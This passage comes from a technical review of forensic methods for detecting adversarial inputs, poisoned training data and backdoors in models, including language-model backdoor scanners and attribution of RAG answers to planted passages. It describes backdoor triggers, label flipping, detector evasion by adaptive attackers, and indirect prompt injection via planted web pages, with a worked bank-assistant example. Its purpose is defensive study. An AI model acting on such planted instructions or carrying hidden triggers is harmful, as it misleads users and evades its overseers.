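Watson and Al Moubayed, in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, applied this approach to medical data. One of their models detected enlarged hearts in chest X-rays with 82% accuracy. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of the Basic Iterative Method, reduced that accuracy to 0%. Supervised detectors based on SHAP values correctly classified 99% to 100% of the X-rays as altered or genuine. On two sets of patient records, a supervised detector was only 77% and 81% accurate. Watson and Al Moubayed attribute this partly to LAVA, the attack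 they used on the records, which bases its changes on how much each entry matters to the model and disturbs the SHAP values less.

*Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations* (Huber, Kühn and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to text. The attack replaces words with synonyms until the classifier changes its answer, without introducing spelling errors. Huber and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are real. Their best detectors scored 0.96 on film reviews from IMDb, 0.94 on Yelp reviews, 0.91 on news articles and 0.77 on SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts. The Yelp figure comes from fewer than 200 test texts. The classifier was an older type of network, and they left transformers, the type used in current language models, to future research.

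### A detector trained only on unaltered traffic

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (Sharma, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent detector for networks of connected devices, such as sensors and household appliances. It protects a neural network that uses 39 features to label traffic as harmless or malicious. The traffic data come from 105 real devices in the CIC-IoT2023 dataset.

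The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Sharma and colleagues trained it only on the SHAP values of unaltered traffic. Its reconstruction error is larger for unfamiliar explanations, so the error can serve as an anomaly score. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the errors on unaltered validation data.

They tested it against three attacks: PGD, its single-step version FGSM, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that moves an input across the decision boundary. The detector wrongly flagged 45 of 10,000 unaltered records (0.45%). Out of 10,000 altered records for each attack, it missed 52 from FGSM, none from PGD and 96 from DeepFool. The attacks changed the explanations a great deal. The time between packets ranked 33rd in importance for unaltered traffic, 2nd after FGSM and 4th after PGD.

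There are reasons to wait for a replication before relying on these figures. A table of average attributions gives identical values for FGSM and DeepFool on all 39 features, and Sharma and colleagues don't explain why. According to the formulas, the training set contains only explanations of malicious traffic. In use, nobody knows in advance which traffic is malicious, and explanations of harmless traffic might differ from the autoencoder's training data as much as those of a disguised attack. They give no separate false-alarm rate for harmless traffic.

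They also don't describe any step that keeps the altered records valid. Some may describe traffic that breaks the protocol rules discussed in the previous section, and a simple rule check would catch those records without using explanations.

### Attacks missing from the training data

An investigator rarely knows which method an attacker used, so a detector's performance on unseen attacks matters more than its performance on familiar ones. In the clearest comparison, Watson and Al Moubayed trained each detector for X-rays on one attack and tested it on another. They used PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that produces a wrong answer.

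| Detector | Accuracy on the attack used in training | Accuracy on the other attack |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, simple network on SHAP values | 99–100% | 46–58% |
| Supervised, convolutional network on SHAP values | 100% | 55–65% |
| Autoencoder on SHAP values | 79% | 77–79% |
| Variational autoencoder on SHAP values | 85–88% | 86–88% |
| ML-LOO | 71–78% | 71% |
| Kernel density, no explanation | 83–84% | 66–72% |

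The supervised detectors fell from nearly perfect to little better than guessing, while the autoencoders hardly changed. Watson and Al Moubayed still used known attacks to train the classifier that separates the autoencoders' large reconstruction errors from small ones. The autoencoders did poorly on the patient records, with accuracies of 65% to 66% on one set and 53% on the other. Kernel density, which measures how unusual the model's internal activity is, scored 67% on both.

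Fidel and colleagues seem to contradict this. Their supervised detector had an AUC of 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST for attacks left out of its training, about the same as for known attacks. But they trained it on many attacks and left out one combination of algorithm and distance measure at a time, so when they left out one version of PGD, for example, another could remain in the training data.

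A supervised detector seems to generalise to attacks that resemble those it was trained on. Yang and colleagues trained ML-LOO on the Carlini-Wagner attack alone and allowed 1% false alarms. It caught 72% of DeepFool images and 82% of Boundary attack images. Both attacks keep changes small by the same distance measure as Carlini-Wagner. ML-LOO caught only 21% of PGD images and 4% of FGSM images, although it caught 82% of FGSM images when trained on that attack.

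Detectors can transfer as poorly to new data as to new attacks. When Huber and colleagues applied a detector trained on one set of reviews to another, the F1 scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.71. Half of the texts were altered, so a detector that flagged every text would score 0.67, and only one of the four combinations they report beat that.

An anomaly detector is the better choice for unknown attacks, but it can mistake unusual genuine inputs for attacks. X-rays showing an enlarged heart made up 29% of Watson and Al Moubayed's data but 40% of their anomaly detectors' errors. In a hospital, such a detector's errors might be concentrated among the patients the hospital most needs to diagnose.

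### Detectors that use no explanation

Explaining every input is worthwhile only if it catches attacks that a simpler detector would miss. Yang and colleagues compared ML-LOO with three detectors that use the model's internal activity directly. On one CIFAR-10 model, with the Carlini-Wagner attack and a false-alarm rate of 1%, ML-LOO caught 86% of altered images and the best of the other detectors caught 57%. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, ML-LOO and one of the others both caught 98%. On a second CIFAR-10 model, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, ML-LOO caught 33% and the best of the others caught 48%.

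Huber and colleagues report a large advantage over FGWS, a detector that looks for unusually rare words, which scored 0.77 on IMDb and 0.63 on SST-2. They took those scores from the FGWS paper and didn't rerun FGWS on their own test sets. Sharma and colleagues compared their detector only with an adversarially trained network, which raised 265 false alarms in 10,000 and missed between 790 and 3,351 altered records per attack. They didn't test a second autoencoder on the raw traffic features, which would have shown whether SHAP contributed anything.

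Fidel and colleagues also omit this comparison, which matters even more in their case because only a linear step separates the penultimate layer from the class scores. If SHAP explains those scores before the model converts them to probabilities, each unit's attribution is its activity minus its average, multiplied by a fixed weight. A detector would then learn very little from the attributions that it couldn't learn from the activity itself. Fidel and colleagues also list results from earlier detectors, including a statistical test that caught 99.1% of PGD images with 0.2% false alarms. The models and attack settings differed, so these figures don't establish which method is better.

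Some recent detectors don't use the protected model's explanations. *FeatureLens* (2025) presents a detector that uses image statistics, such as how the image's detail is spread across fine and coarse patterns. It uses SHAP only to show which statistics the detector relies on. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses the protected model's internal representations.

### Attackers who know about the detector

The attacks in these studies aimed only to change the classifier's answer. They were not optimized to keep the explanation normal, so the abnormal explanation was a side effect. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the detector and designs the attack with it in mind, may be able to avoid that side effect. A test without adaptive attackers only measures how well the detector catches attackers who don't know about it.

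Researchers have shown that attacks can mislead a classifier and its explanation together, which *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) calls a worst-case scenario. *GraphRectify* notes that adaptive attacks can often bypass other kinds of detector that looked reliable against ordinary attacks.

| Study | Tested on attacks not used in training | Compared with detectors that use no explanation | Adaptive attacker |
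|---|---|---|---|
| Fidel and colleagues | Yes, one combination at a time | Only by listing published results | No, left to future work |
| Saito and Wang | No | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, three | Not in the main experiments |
| Watson and Al Moubayed | Yes | Yes, one | No, left to future work |
| Huber and colleagues | No, one attack only | Yes, from published results | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Yes, all three | No | No |

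Fidel and colleagues were aware of the problem and cite a 2017 paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that reports bypassing ten detection methods. They add that adapting an attack to their detector is "not trivial", because SHAP values are not differentiable, which rules out the most direct use of gradients. That may make the attacker's job harder, but we can't infer from it how many attacks would get through.

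Yang and colleagues made the test somewhat harder by varying how confident the model was in its wrong answer. ML-LOO caught 25% of these mixed-confidence Carlini-Wagner images at a 1% false-alarm rate, even though it had trained on such images. The three detectors that did not use explanations caught between 1% and 4%. The attacker in this test still did not take the detector into account.

A convincing test would give the attacker the explanation method, the reference data, the detector and its threshold. An attack would count as successful only if the classifier got the input wrong and the detector failed to flag it. The final evaluation in *GraphRectify* uses attacks that aim for both outcomes.

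Another option is a mathematical guarantee, which *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) provides for classifiers that take a vote among many predictions, each based on a random group of features. An attacker can change a group's vote only by altering a feature in that group. If the attack changes the overall result, some of the altered features must have swung votes, and the method's attributions reflect this. *EnsembleSHAP* proves that at least a certain number of the altered features will appear among the most important ones, provided the attacker changes no more than a set number. The guarantee covers attacks that try to preserve the explanation, but it applies only to this type of classifier. It helps an investigator find the altered features, not determine whether anyone altered the input.

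A detector that hasn't been tested against adaptive attackers can still be useful against people who run ready-made attack tools. An investigator can treat its alerts as leads, but shouldn't take the absence of an alert as evidence that an input is genuine.

### How many alerts are real

Half of the inputs in the tests by Huber and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues were altered, but attacks are rare in most real systems. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are attacks, and a detector catches 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It raises 95 true alerts and 4,995 false ones (5% of the 99,900 genuine inputs), so only about 1.9% of its 5,090 alerts are real.

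In general, if p is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = d × p / [d × p + f × (1 − p)]

Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of flagged inputs that are attacks only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more.

| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
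|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.45% | 95 | 450 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

The detector built by Sharma and colleagues caught at least 99% of each type of attack and had a false-alarm rate of 0.45%. More than 99% of its alerts in the test were real. If one input in a thousand were an attack, the same detector would raise about 99 true alerts and 450 false ones per 100,000 inputs, so only 18% of its alerts would be real. For half the alerts to be real at that attack rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

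A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at such low false-alarm rates. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, which used CIFAR-100 images and the Carlini-Wagner attack, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.958 but caught only 7% of altered images at a 1% false-alarm rate. Anyone judging a detector therefore needs to know its detection rate at the false-alarm rate they can tolerate.

Showing that the false-alarm rate is low enough also takes a lot of genuine data. Yang and colleagues tested each attack with 1,000 genuine images, so a rate of 0.1% would mean a single false alarm. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, an investigator needs about 3,000 genuine inputs with no false alarms, and more if any occur.

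Those inputs should include some that the model misclassifies. Yang and colleagues used only images that the model had classified correctly, but a deployed model also misclassifies some genuine inputs, and the explanations of those errors may look odd too. Fidel and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 model that misclassified 6.6% of test images. At that rate, the model would misclassify about 6,600 of 99,900 genuine inputs, or 66 for every attack. If the detector flagged a tenth of these, it would raise 660 more false alerts.

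Even the detector with a 5% false-alarm rate has some use. A flagged input is about 19 times as likely to be an attack as a randomly chosen one, which could justify a quick second check but would be a poor reason to block a customer automatically.

### The cost of explaining every input

The detector classifies each input from its explanation, so every input needs one. Explaining 100,000 inputs with KernelSHAP would take 20 billion queries, at the 200,000 queries per explanation in the previous section's example. With 100 reference records, DeepSHAP, which Fidel, Huber, Sharma and their colleagues used, would take about 10 million forward passes and as many backward passes for the same inputs.

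Leave-one-out queries the model once for every value it masks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Watson and Al Moubayed call the method impractical for data with that many features.

Delays matter as well as computing costs. Explaining 100,000 inputs one after another would take ten seconds with standard SHAP and about 56 hours with the rule-aware version, based on the speeds El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured for a tree ensemble. Sharma and colleagues say their detector is fast enough for devices with limited resources, but they report no timings and ran their experiments on a data-centre graphics processor.

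Detectors that use the model's internal activity usually need less extra computation, because the model computes that activity anyway. An operator could run one on every input and explain only the inputs it flags. With the 5% false-alarm rate above, that means 5,090 explanations instead of 100,000. If the explanation-based detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, both would flag about 90 attacks and 250 genuine inputs, so roughly a quarter of the remaining alerts would be real. The actual share would probably be lower, since an unusual but genuine input could easily trigger both detectors.

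## Looking for poisoned data and backdoors

If an attacker has already tampered with the model, the investigator has to examine the model itself, because checking inputs for manipulation doesn't help much. The available methods depend on whether the investigator has a trusted earlier version, the training data, or only the finished model.

### Broad and narrow poisoning

Poisoning is easier to see when it changes many predictions. Suppose the 1,000 payments in the fraud example are the training data, and the clean scores match the true rates of fraud, 80% with feature A and 20% without it. One attacker relabels 100 records, a quarter of the frauds with A, as genuine. A model trained on the altered data learns the score 0.2 + 0.4A.

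Another attacker relabels only the five frauds that have both B and C. All ten payments with this combination are now labelled genuine, so a sufficiently flexible model learns to score them 0 and ends up identical to the tampered model.

| Reading | Clean model | 100 records relabelled | 5 records relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.495 |
| Partial dependence, A = 0 to A = 1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.198 to 0.792 |
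| Average absolute attribution of A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.297 |
| Average absolute attribution of B | 0 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Payments whose score changes | – | 500 | 10 |
| Largest change in one score | – | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The broad attack shows clearly in the averages. At a threshold of 0.5 it changes no decisions, but at 0.7 it would let every payment through. The narrow attack moves none of the averages by more than 0.01, so the investigator has to look at individual records or curves to find it.

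Both attacks are examples of label flipping, which changes labels and leaves the rest of the data unchanged. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites work on spam filters in which flipping a small fraction of the spam labels made detection much worse.

### Comparing the model with an earlier version

An investigator who has a trusted earlier model can run it and the new model on the same reference records, then sort the records by how much the score changed. They can also draw both models' effect plots on the same grid and compare average attributions computed with the same settings. If they have the new model's training data, they should score those records with both models too, because the models may differ most on the poisoned ones.

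The credit-default case shows why sorting matters. The eight records that Hall altered each scored between 0.35 and 0.43 lower under the poisoned model than under the earlier one, but together they would lower the average over all 30,000 records by only about 0.0001. In a sorted list, the eight would probably be near the top. We can't tell how many unaltered records would rank as high, because Hall compared the two models only on the altered ones.

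The two models may also differ for reasons unrelated to the poisoning. Hall trained the new model without monotonicity constraints, which are rules such as "a later payment may never lower the predicted risk". He loaded the earlier model from a file and did not list its settings. If the earlier model had such constraints, it could not have learned some of the patterns available to the new one, which would explain part of the gap between them.

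A large part of the fall could also be an accident of where each model put a boundary. The altered records have a repayment status halfway between one and two months late, which doesn't occur in the genuine data. A decision tree that separates records one month late from those two months late has to put the boundary somewhere between them, so two trees trained on clean data could put the altered records on opposite sides. The side matters because, in the credit model from Hall's debugging notebook, the average prediction more than doubled between one month late and two.

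A model trained on the unaltered records, with the same code and settings as the poisoned one, would settle both questions. Hall could have trained one, but most investigators don't have the unaltered records. They can still ask for the earlier model's settings, and they can retrain on the suspect data with several random seeds to see how much scores vary by chance.

In *Using XAI Techniques to Detect Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks on Healthcare Applications*, Megdadi and Butt (2025) base a warning system on this kind of comparison. It monitors the overall influence of a few chosen features on a model that diagnoses hypothyroidism, where poisoned data could delay treatment, and issues a warning if a feature's influence crosses a preset threshold. Megdadi and Butt acknowledge that choosing the features requires some prior knowledge of the attacker's goal, and that the method can miss attacks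 or raise false alarms.

The fraud example suggests that such an alarm would miss attacks that relabel only a few records. If it went off whenever a feature's average attribution changed by 0.05 or more, it would catch the attacker who relabelled 100 records but miss the one who relabelled five.

Credit and fraud models are often decision trees or other traditional models. In *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*, Paracha (2025) notes that most defences against poisoning are for deep learning. The tests described below all use image or language networks, so their results may not hold for models trained on tables of payments.

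### Grouping the training rows by explanation

An investigator who has the training data can look for poisoned rows directly. They compute attributions for the suspect model's prediction on every row, group the rows by label, and check whether some rows in a class have very different attributions from the rest. Poisoned rows may have the same label as clean ones, but the model should have learned to classify them using different features.

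In the poisoned fraud data, 505 payments have the label "genuine", and ten of them contain the trigger. SHAP assigns B and C attributions of −0.342 each in five of the ten and −0.153 each in the other five. In all the other payments, both attributions are within 0.038 of zero. On a plot of B's attribution against C's, the ten would be well separated from the rest.

Only five of them have a false label, though, and the other five are genuine records that happen to share the trigger. A legitimate gift-card scheme could also produce a group like this, so the investigator still has to find out where the records came from.

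A clustering program could miss the group of triggered payments. The usual choice, k-means, divides the rows into a fixed number of groups, making each as compact as possible. With two groups, it would split the 505 payments according to their attributions for A, which vary far more across the class, and put half of the triggered payments in each group.

In *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022) tried this approach on German traffic signs. They put a 3-by-3-pixel sticker on some pictures of 50 km/h signs and relabelled them as 80 km/h. They then made a heatmap for each picture in the 80 km/h class using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share of the score. This method needs access to the network's internals and is neither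 SHAP nor LIME. Finally, they used k-means to split the heatmaps into two groups, with a distance measure that allows for stickers in different places.

They compared this with activation clustering, which doesn't use explanations. As *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) describes it, the investigator trains a network on the untrusted data, runs the same data through it, and clusters the activations of the last hidden layer.

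| Poisoned share of the class | Poisoned images found, heatmaps | Clean images flagged, heatmaps | Poisoned images found, activations | Clean images flagged, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 99.9% | 0% | 90.8% | 3.3% |
| 15% | 100% | 0% | 99.3% | 27.5% |
| 10% | 92.9% | 0% | 96.2% | 13.8% |
| 5% | 90.8% | 0.1% | 20.7% | 40.1% |
| 2% | 0% | 46.1% | 0% | 46.0% |

Heatmaps were far better when 5% of the class was poisoned. At 2%, both methods split the clean images roughly in half and found none of the poisoned ones, even though the backdoor still worked every time. The triggered payments in the fraud example make up a similar share of their class, about 2%. Schulth and colleagues also assumed that the investigator already knew which class to examine.

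The paper reports that heatmap clustering performed consistently better than activation clustering, but its results include an exception. In one test, the attacker kept the correct labels and used fainter stickers. At one of the fainter settings, activation clustering found 90% of the poisoned images and heatmap clustering found 74%. Heatmap clustering also takes much longer to run.

Some attacks leave nothing in the training images for a heatmap to highlight. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies one such attack, FLIP, which changes labels but not images. When 3% of the CIFAR-10 labels were changed, the trained model classified 99.7% of triggered images from the attacked class as the attacker's target class, even though no training image contained the trigger.

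To look for the false labels, Dey and Islam measured how many of each image's 20 nearest neighbours had a different label from it. The results depended on which network's features they used to measure distance. For dogs relabelled as cats, the poisoned model's own features gave an AUC of 0.546, little better than guessing, because the model had already learned to fit the false labels. Features from DINOv2, a public image network that was not trained on the labels, gave an AUC of 0.967. Features from a network of the same design as the poisoned model, but trained on clean labels, gave 0.995.

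Dey and Islam didn't test attributions, but attributions computed from the suspect model could have the same weakness. A bank has no public equivalent of DINOv2 for its payment records, so the trusted earlier model may be the best substitute. It can show which labels look wrong, but not what the suspect model learned from them.

### Searching a finished model

An investigator who has only a finished model and some clean inputs can't group training rows, and may have no triggered input to explain. The early explanation-based searches for this situation examined image classifiers. They required access to the model's internals because they used gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would raise or lower a class score.

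*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) uses a few clean images to compute heatmaps for every class the model could choose, including the wrong ones. The highlighted pixels for the attacker's target class tend to form a small, smooth patch that stays in the same place, while those for an ordinary class change from image to image. The method combines measures of size, smoothness and consistency across images into one score per class and flags any class whose score is unusually low.

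Huang and colleagues compared NeuronInspect with Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign any image to that class, and it flags a class if its pattern is much smaller than the others. On traffic signs, Huang and colleagues tried 20 combinations of trigger pattern, position and size. NeuronInspect flagged only the correct class in all 20. Neural Cleanse did so in 11, and it detected none of the largest triggers. It also took 557 seconds per model, compared with 54 for NeuronInspect.

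The results show very little about false alarms, because Huang and colleagues tested only one clean model for each dataset. The clean model for handwritten digits scored 1.77, not far below the alarm threshold of 2. The researchers also weighted the three measures differently for digits and traffic signs, and someone with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which weights to choose.

Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, ran a much larger test on four collections of about 800 to 1,100 models each, half of them with backdoors. Three of the collections came from TrojAI. Their method works in three steps:

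1. Take clean images and compute how much each unit in the penultimate layer contributes to a class the model did not predict. The gradient-based attributions are high for units that respond to the trigger, even when the trigger is absent.
2. Switch on the highest-ranked units a few at a time and record how fast accuracy falls. It falls faster in a model with a backdoor.
3. Give the resulting curves to a second network, trained on hundreds of models known to be clean or backdoored.

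The table gives the AUC for this method and for three searches that don't use explanations.

| Method | Digits | TrojAI round 1 | TrojAI round 2 | TrojAI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual attributions (integrated gradients) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Cassandra (adversarial changes that work on any image) | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Neural Cleanse (trigger reconstruction) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
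| ULP (generated noise patterns) | 0.54 | 0.55 | – | – |

Attributions clearly outperformed Cassandra only in round 2, which introduced more model designs, as well as triggers that changed the colouring of the whole image. In the other three collections, the two methods performed almost equally well. Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing in round 1. Sikka and colleagues think this was because those models had only five classes, too few for one to stand out.

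The method detects broad backdoors much better than narrow ones. In round 2, a version of it had an AUC of 0.95 for triggers that worked on images of every class, but 0.63 for triggers that worked on two classes and 0.55 for those that worked on one. An attacker who only wants stop signs misread would probably escape detection.

None of these searches uses SHAP or LIME. Sikka and colleagues left Shapley values to future work. The attack in *Trigger Where It Hurts* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2025) uses SHAP-style attributions to decide where in a text to put a trigger.

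### Scanning language models

The newest searches are for language models, and most of them examine the model's internal activity instead of attributing its output to the input. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner based on three signs of a backdoor:

- When the trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This leaves a recognisable pattern in its attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input affect the next word. The output also becomes much less random.
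- The model tends to have memorised its poisoned training examples. Prompting it with the formatting tokens that normally surround a chat message can make it reproduce some of them, including the trigger.
- Approximate versions of the trigger often work too. In some models, a single token from it is enough.

The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these signs. It needs the model's files but no gradients or further training.

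According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a backdoor scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Backdoors that produce varied output, such as insecure code, are harder to detect. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six such models. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss other types of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences.

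The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of this in a backdoored model they had trained. Their own method is a substitute for comparing the suspect model with an earlier version when none is available. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour without the backdoor. The investigator then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and reads the ones on which they differ most.

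Prompts related to the trigger also tend to rank high, so an investigator who doesn't know the trigger still has something to find. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on eight backdoored models with 518 groups of prompts. They scored the ten top-ranked groups on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. The scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.74, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order.

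However, the test somewhat favoured the method. A language model that knew nothing about the backdoors wrote the prompts, but Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. Someone investigating an unknown backdoor can't be sure that their collection does.

They also tested the method against an attacker who knows about it and trains the backdoored model to stay close to the public one. They report that this attacker could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. This is a harder test than most of the input detectors in the previous section faced.

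### Confirming by intervention

A suspicious feature or group of rows may have nothing to do with the bad behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into many separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some could cause it with no trigger present.

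The most direct test is to add the suspected trigger to clean inputs and count how many outputs change. In the fraud example, adding B and C to the 990 payments that lack the full combination lowers every score to 0 and changes 495 decisions. The same edit does not change any of the clean model's outputs.

Tests on real models need a baseline, because clean models also make mistakes. Dey and Islam found that a model trained on clean labels classified 6.1% of triggered dog pictures as cats, but only 0.1% of triggered truck pictures as deer. Simply covering part of an image can also change the prediction, so it helps to repeat the test with a random pattern of the same size.

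The investigator should count changed outputs separately for each class. A trigger that works on only one of 20 equally common classes will change at most 5% of all outputs, even if it never fails on that class.

For language models, a guess at the trigger often doesn't have to be exact. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A test that has no effect is weaker evidence than one that does. In the fraud example, someone who had correctly identified B but not C would see no effect in 90% of payments.

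An investigator who has the training data and code can also remove the suspect rows, retrain, and repeat the trigger test. For comparison, they should retrain after removing the same number of randomly chosen rows.

Dey and Islam judged every defence by retraining the model after the defence had removed suspect rows. In their truck-and-deer test, the trigger worked 99.7% of the time before any rows were removed. SPECTRE, which looks for outliers in the poisoned model's internal activity, reduced this to about 1%, but only by deleting 20% of every class. A check based on DINOv2 features deleted 6% of the data and gave a lower attack success rate and a more accurate model. On three harder pairs of classes, about a quarter of the attack survived that check.

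A better detection score also didn't guarantee a safer model after retraining. A method called Confident Learning had a higher AUC than the DINOv2 check on two of the four pairs, but on the dog-and-cat pair, the model retrained after using it had 2.6 times the attack success rate. Dey and Islam also found that catching more poisoned rows eventually stopped weakening the attack.

The fraud example shows one way a backdoor can survive the removal of every poisoned row. If the investigator deletes only the five relabelled payments and retrains, five legitimate payments with B and C remain, and a flexible model will still learn to score the combination 0. If the investigator deletes all ten payments with B and C, the training data contain no examples of the combination, and the score depends on the type of model. Restoring the five correct labels and retraining brings back the clean model.

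## Tracing a language model's bad answer to the text that caused it

An attacker can make a language model give a bad answer by planting text that the model will read, without tampering with the model itself. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program picks passages from a database or the web and the model uses them to answer the user's question. Anyone who can edit a page that the search might return can add a false statement (knowledge corruption) or an instruction to the model (indirect prompt injection). An investigator who has the bad answer and the context (all the passages the model received) can try to work out which passages were responsible.

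*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passages that cause an answer from passages that support it. Citations usually identify supporting passages. If a model misreads a true passage and gives a wrong answer, the passage caused the answer but doesn't support it, so an investigator looking only for support would miss it.

### Treating each passage as a feature

The ideas behind LIME and SHAP carry over if each passage counts as a feature. A passage can be a sentence, a paragraph or a block of 100 words. Removing one is simpler than removing a feature from a payment, because the investigator can delete it from the prompt and needs no reference data to replace it. The value of a set of passages S is the probability that the model gives the bad answer when its prompt contains only those passages:

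v(S) = P(bad answer | question, passages in S)

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each, so v(S) is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If only one sentence of a long answer is wrong, the investigator can use the probability of that sentence, given the text before it.

The simplest method scores each passage by computing v with that passage as the only context. Leave-one-out instead deletes one passage at a time from the full context and records how far v falls.

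ContextCite is a form of LIME. It creates variants of the context by keeping or deleting each passage at random with equal probability. It weights all variants equally, so there is no kernel width to choose. It converts v(S) to log-odds, ln[v / (1 − v)], which suit a linear formula better because they aren't confined between 0 and 1. It then fits the formula with the lasso, which helps because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues got a good fit for a context of 98 sentences from 32 variants, while leave-one-out would have needed 98 variants.

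To compute Shapley values, the investigator treats each passage as a player. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that exact computation is feasible only for a small number of documents, so for longer contexts the investigator randomly samples some of the orders in which passages can be added. Each order takes about one query per passage, so 20 orders of 200 passages take about 4,000 queries.

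### Two planted passages and a harmless one

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant which number to call about a suspicious payment, and the assistant gives a fraudster's number. Its context contained two planted pages, P1 and P2, that each give the fraudster's number, and a genuine page, P3, about opening hours. Either planted page alone is enough to make the assistant give the fraudster's number. To keep the arithmetic simple, v is 1 if the assistant gives that number and 0 if it doesn't.

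Leave-one-out gives every passage a score of 0. If the investigator deletes P1 or P2, the model still gets the number from the other, and deleting P3 makes no difference. Shapley values avoid the mistake of giving P1 and P2 no credit. P1 raises v from 0 to 1 whenever it joins before P2, which happens in three of the six orders, so it gets 1/2. P2 also gets 1/2, and P3 gets 0.

Suppose the attacker has split the message between two pages. P1 tells customers with suspicious payments to call the "Harbour Desk", and P2 gives the fraudster's number as the Harbour Desk's. The model needs both pages to give the number, just as the tampered fraud model needs both B and C. Scoring each passage on its own therefore gives every passage a 0.

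| Method | Either planted page is enough (P1, P2, P3) | The model needs both (P1, P2, P3) |
|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Equal-weight linear fit | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Shapley values | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

The linear fit is ContextCite without the lasso or the log-odds, which are infinite when v is exactly 0 or 1. The linear fit and the Shapley values find both planted pages in either case, but each method's scores are the same in the two columns, so they can't show whether the attacker needed one page or two. Deleting P1 alone does show this, because the fraudster's number stays in the answer if either page is enough and disappears if the model needs both.

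Sampling is less reliable when the same planted message appears many times. Suppose there are five planted passages, and any one of them is enough to cause the bad answer. In each random order, only the first of the five to be added gets credit, so five orders would credit 3.4 of them on average, and 20 orders would credit 4.9. ContextCite has a similar problem because a random variant omits all five copies only one time in 32. With 32 variants, there is about a 36% chance that the bad answer never goes away, and the linear fit then has no change in the answer to attribute to the passages.

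### Searching a long context with TracLLM

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, save queries by scoring groups of passages before single ones. The investigator chooses K, the number of passages to look for. With 200 passages and K = 5, the search works like this:

1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than K groups. Here that gives eight groups of 25 passages.
2. Score each group with an attribution method, such as Shapley values with the groups as players.
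3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and drop the rest from the context.
4. Split each remaining group in half, and repeat the scoring and dropping until the five groups are single passages.

The search takes six rounds. For each sampled order, it takes at most 58 queries instead of 200, and the queries get shorter as the context shrinks.

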